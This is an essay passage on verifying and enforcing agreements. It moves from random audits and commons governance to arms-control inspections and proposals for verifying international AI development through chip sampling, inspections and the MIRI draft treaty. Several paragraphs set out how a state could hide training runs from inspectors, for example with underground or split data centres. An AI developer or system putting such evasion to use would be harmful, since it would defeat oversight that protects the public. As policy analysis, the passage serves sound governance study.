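Inspectors must choose employers at random for audits to assure the parties that others are complying, so an enforcer that also targets employers it suspects has to publish the results of its random audits separately.

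A clean result can also mislead if inspectors often miss violations. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich and colleagues questioned athletes at the 2011 world championships. Each athlete answered either a question about doping or a harmless one, chosen at random, and only the athlete knew which, so a "yes" incriminated nobody. They estimated that about 44% had doped in the previous year, but fewer than 1% of the drug tests at the event came back positive.

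A regulator could question managers in a similar way. Each manager would privately toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads and tell the truth on tails. If 10% of managers approved dismissals without reading the file, about 55% would answer "yes", and the regulator could calculate the 10% from that without learning anything about any individual. Because the coin tosses add noise, an estimate from 1,000 answers would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The survey would not deter anyone, but it would provide the total, which is all that assurance requires.

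Honest inspection results can also break up an agreement that is working, because a small sample can overstate cheating. If 5% of the 1,000 members cheat, there is about a one in ten chance that 50 inspections will find five or more cheats, which would suggest a rate of at least 10%. That is above the 8% limit of the 950 willing employers, so they would abandon the agreement. With 200 inspections, the chance of an estimate above 8% falls to about 1%.

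### When a single cheat matters

When there are many small delegators, only the total number of cheats matters. In the earlier example of a social dilemma, each employer that delegated dismissals cost every other employer $500 a year. Ten cheats would cost a complying employer $5,000, which it could ignore, but a hundred would cost it $50,000. A sample that reliably detects a hundred cheats is therefore good enough, even if it often misses ten.

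Sometimes people can directly measure the total amount of a restricted activity. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that air samples showed someone was probably making it again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. There is no comparable way to measure how many dismissals a machine decided.

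A single cheater matters much more in an agreement among a few AI developers. Suppose five companies promise not to let AI systems run their research, and one breaks the promise. If AI research speeds up further AI research, that company could gain a lead that the others can't close. An inspector who visits one randomly chosen company a year has at most a 20% chance of catching it that year, and she may arrive after the lead has become permanent. Four clean visits in a row would not reassure the rivals much either.

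But a small group of companies is also cheap to watch continuously. Ten full-time inspectors at $200,000 each could cover five companies, two per company, for $2 million a year. Inspecting rarely would save little money, and the companies are more likely to object to resident inspectors learning their secrets than to the cost.

### Neighbours as inspectors

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called paying taxes "quasi-voluntary" compliance, because people choose to pay but the state can punish those it catches not paying. On her account, taxpayers cooperate when they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and expect other taxpayers to pay too. Penalties matter to honest taxpayers partly because they keep others from taking advantage of them.

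Elinor Ostrom used Levi's idea in *Governing the Commons* (1990) to explain why some communities had shared pasture, forest or water for centuries without ruining it. The users, or guards who answered to them, monitored compliance, often as a by-product of other work. In Spanish irrigation systems where farmers took turns, the next farmer in line waited by the canal, so the one before him could not easily run over his time. The waiting farmer could not start early either, because his neighbour was still there.

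The graduated penalties in these communities often started low. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand cash and saké on the spot, while serious or repeated offences could lead to ostracism. Ostrom argued that a large fine on someone in temporary difficulty could make him resentful and less willing to follow the rules later. A small fine reminds him of the rules and shows everyone else that the monitoring works.

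Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked Ostrom's conclusions against 91 later studies and found them well supported. Communities that cooperate well may find it easier to organise monitoring, so these studies don't prove that monitoring caused their success.

Experiments suggest that many people cooperate conditionally. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked subjects how much they would pay into a common fund for each average amount that others might pay. About half paid more when others did, and about 30% paid nothing whatever the others did.

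Evidence from taxes is mixed. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2017), in *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector*, studied British taxpayers with overdue bills, who had already declared what they owed and could not hide it. They reported that these taxpayers were more likely to pay after a letter told them that most people pay on time. But Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod (2001) found little or no effect when Minnesota sent a similar message to people who had not yet filed their returns.

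Ostrom's findings are compatible with the case for heavy penalties, because mild penalties are enough only where neighbours watch each other closely. Employers rarely see how their rivals dismiss people. And someone who would contribute nothing to the common fund whatever others did will be deterred only by a penalty larger than the gain from not contributing.

Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld compared mild and severe penalties in a laboratory experiment on contributing to a common fund (*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, 2006). A severe penalty worked almost perfectly. A mild one, too small to deter a selfish subject, did little when the experimenters imposed it, but raised contributions considerably when the group had voted for it. Tyran and Feld argue that the vote led people to expect others to comply. The subjects knew that the experimenters would detect every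 violation, so the experiment did not test rare inspection.

In some German firms, a works council elected by employees can monitor dismissals much as a neighbour might. The employer must tell the council its reasons before every dismissal and hear its response. Otherwise the dismissal is void, though the employer faces no further penalty. The council knows the workplace and can ask a manager about the file, and a manager who had only clicked "approve" might struggle to answer. However, most German workplaces have no council, and the manager could ask the software to supply reasons.

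### After a state cheats

A government that breaks a treaty seldom faces a court that can collect a fine. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that arms-control negotiators paid too much attention to detecting violations, because a government planning to cheat cares less about being caught than about what the other side will do afterwards. The other side may do little, because its voters don't want new military spending, its allies doubt the evidence, or its leaders don't want to admit that the treaty they signed has failed.

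Other members can punish a cheat by abandoning the agreement. Write b for what the agreement is worth to a state each year, g for the extra it gains by cheating, r for the rate at which it discounts the future, and p for the annual detection probability. If the others leave for good as soon as they discover the cheating, complying is worth b(1 + r)/r in total and cheating is worth (b + g)(1 + r)/(r + p). Complying is the better choice when

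p > rg / b.

If an agreement is worth $10 billion a year to each member, the gain from cheating is $4 billion and the discount rate is 5%, the threshold chance of discovery is only 2%. It is so low because losing the agreement is a very heavy penalty, which also needs no court to enforce it. But if the other members would leave after only one discovery in ten, the threshold rises to 20%. They have good reason to stay, since they would lose the agreement's benefits too. The formula also assumes that the cheat's gains end with the agreement, which would be false if a secret project gave it a permanent lead in AI.

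The response to one Cold War violation was slow. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government at first said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty.

#### Quotas and unused rights

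New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of these, inspectors visited a base, were told how many warheads each missile carried, and chose one missile to check. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten such checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspections could not be relied on to find a single extra warhead, but they could show that the declarations were broadly accurate.

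The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023, the US State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The war in Ukraine was the main cause of this breakdown, so it is weak evidence of whether 18 inspections were enough.

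The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a stronger right. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. No member used this right in the convention's first quarter-century. A request is a public accusation that may reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. An unused right might still deter cheating, but less so if governments doubt their rivals will ever use it. Routine inspections of declared sites, which don't require an accusation, continue by the thousand.

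Syria's case shows that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had limited responses even when inspectors found a violation. In 2020, investigators for the organisation that runs the convention concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, after the country had joined. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

#### Fines that Europe did not collect

European Union countries agreed to limit government deficits to 3% of national output and to allow fines of up to 0.2% of output for euro countries that do too little to correct an excessive deficit. Detection is close to certain because governments report their accounts to the EU's statistical office. In July 2016, finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their deficits. Spain could have been fined up to about €2 billion. The European Commission recommended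 a fine of zero for both countries, citing their difficult economic circumstances and past reforms, and the ministers accepted this in August.

Fining a government that was short of money would have worsened the problem the rule was meant to solve. The decision not to fine also followed earlier leniency towards larger countries. In 2003, ministers declined to step up proceedings against France and Germany. When a journalist asked in 2016 why France had received extra time to cut its deficit, Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, answered that it was "because it is France". Such treatment gives smaller members reason to doubt that the rules bind everyone.

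The EU did collect smaller fines for false records. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. That was less than a hundredth of the fine that ministers waived the next year, and misreporting left less room for argument about economic policy. Under an AI agreement, modest fines for false declarations might likewise be easier to impose than ruinous fines for forbidden projects.

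### Sampling chips instead of companies

Researchers have proposed ways for states to check each other's AI development, most of which depend on the specialised chips that train large models. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes enforcing limits on training through random inspections. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would retrieve the copies from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

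A single developer's forbidden run occupies many chips, so inspectors can have a good chance of catching it by sampling a small share of them. Shavit calculated that to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 771 chips a year. The figures imply that the run takes up about 0.3% of what the chips can compute in a year, so each sample has about a 0.3% chance of exposing it. Doing this worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

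Inspectors need more samples to detect a smaller forbidden run. Detecting a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 7,700 samples from the same chips. The calculation also covers only chips that inspectors know about.

Later proposals add ways to find hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including satellite images, energy records and customs data, and describes a way to evade each. For example, a state could put a data centre underground, or hide its energy use by building it inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a cheat could spread a large training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

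Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks and propose six layers to carry them out. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's declared models and outputs came from the work it described, that test results for those models are accurate, that known data centres have no unexplained computing time, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat would target the check that is easiest to evade, so the regime is about as likely to catch cheating as its weakest check.

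The six layers are meant to back each other up. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, together they would have a chance of about 88%. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research improves them.

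Physical visits need less preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point and add that greater physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

#### A draft treaty with inspections and consequences

Most of these studies do not cover what happens after a violation is detected. Wasil and colleagues list responses to violations as future work, and Baker and colleagues exclude enforcement. Some proposals do specify enforcement, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed plans for verifying or enforcing AI agreements.

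One detailed answer is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

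The draft therefore uses rare inspections only for undeclared sites. Members could request challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. If a country had one secret data centre among 1,000 possible hiding places, 20 random inspections would have only a 2% chance of finding it, so inspectors would depend on tips and intelligence.

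The approval rule is a weakness because the treaty's executive council would begin with the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, yet members have still been reluctant to request one. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having the two countries run independent checks, with access to everything the treaty's technical body collects.

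Under the draft, the consequences for violations start with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a state trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence, and that governments would act once they understood the danger. Smaller countries might well believe the threat. Two nuclear powers would be less likely to believe it from each other, because an attack could start a war worse than most violations. The threat might still deter a secret project if each government thought superintelligence would kill everyone, but a government that believed this would have little wish to cheat anyway.

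The treaty would also need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years, two chips could do roughly what 16 do now. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors can't detect this research by counting chips, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and monitoring researchers' jobs.

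### What treaty methods offer for everyday delegation

These proposals deliberately exclude small-scale use. Shavit considers it unacceptable to police personal computers, and Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft would let existing AI services keep running, so an employer could still use them to choose whom to dismiss.

A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. Reading a 10,000-token personnel file takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, one five-billionth of the training run in Shavit's example. A modern chip can do that in a few seconds, so no practical sample of chips would catch it.

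Even an inspector who found that computation would not learn who made the decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for instance, they measured neutrons to distinguish banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no equivalent test for harmful behaviour in AI systems. Measuring how much attention a manager gave a file would be no easier.

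Treaties could do more by regulating the models that many people use. One rule that inspectors might check, according to Baker and colleagues, is that mass-deployed models follow agreed norms. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse to violate international agreements. States could require such models to decline to make the final decision on a dismissal. Inspectors would then examine a few developers instead of thousands of employers. But an employer could ask the model to score its workers and then dismiss those with the lowest scores, and the model could hardly distinguish this use from lawful advice. Other employers could switch to open-weight models released before the rule.

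Treaty methods are best suited to limiting the delegation of AI research itself, because a developer that hands much of its research to AI systems runs them on thousands of its own chips. Baker and colleagues cover the large-scale use of models as well as their training, so inspectors could sample the systems' output and estimate how much of it was research. They would still have to judge whether a person had directed the work, and a developer could have someone approve each experiment in a few seconds.
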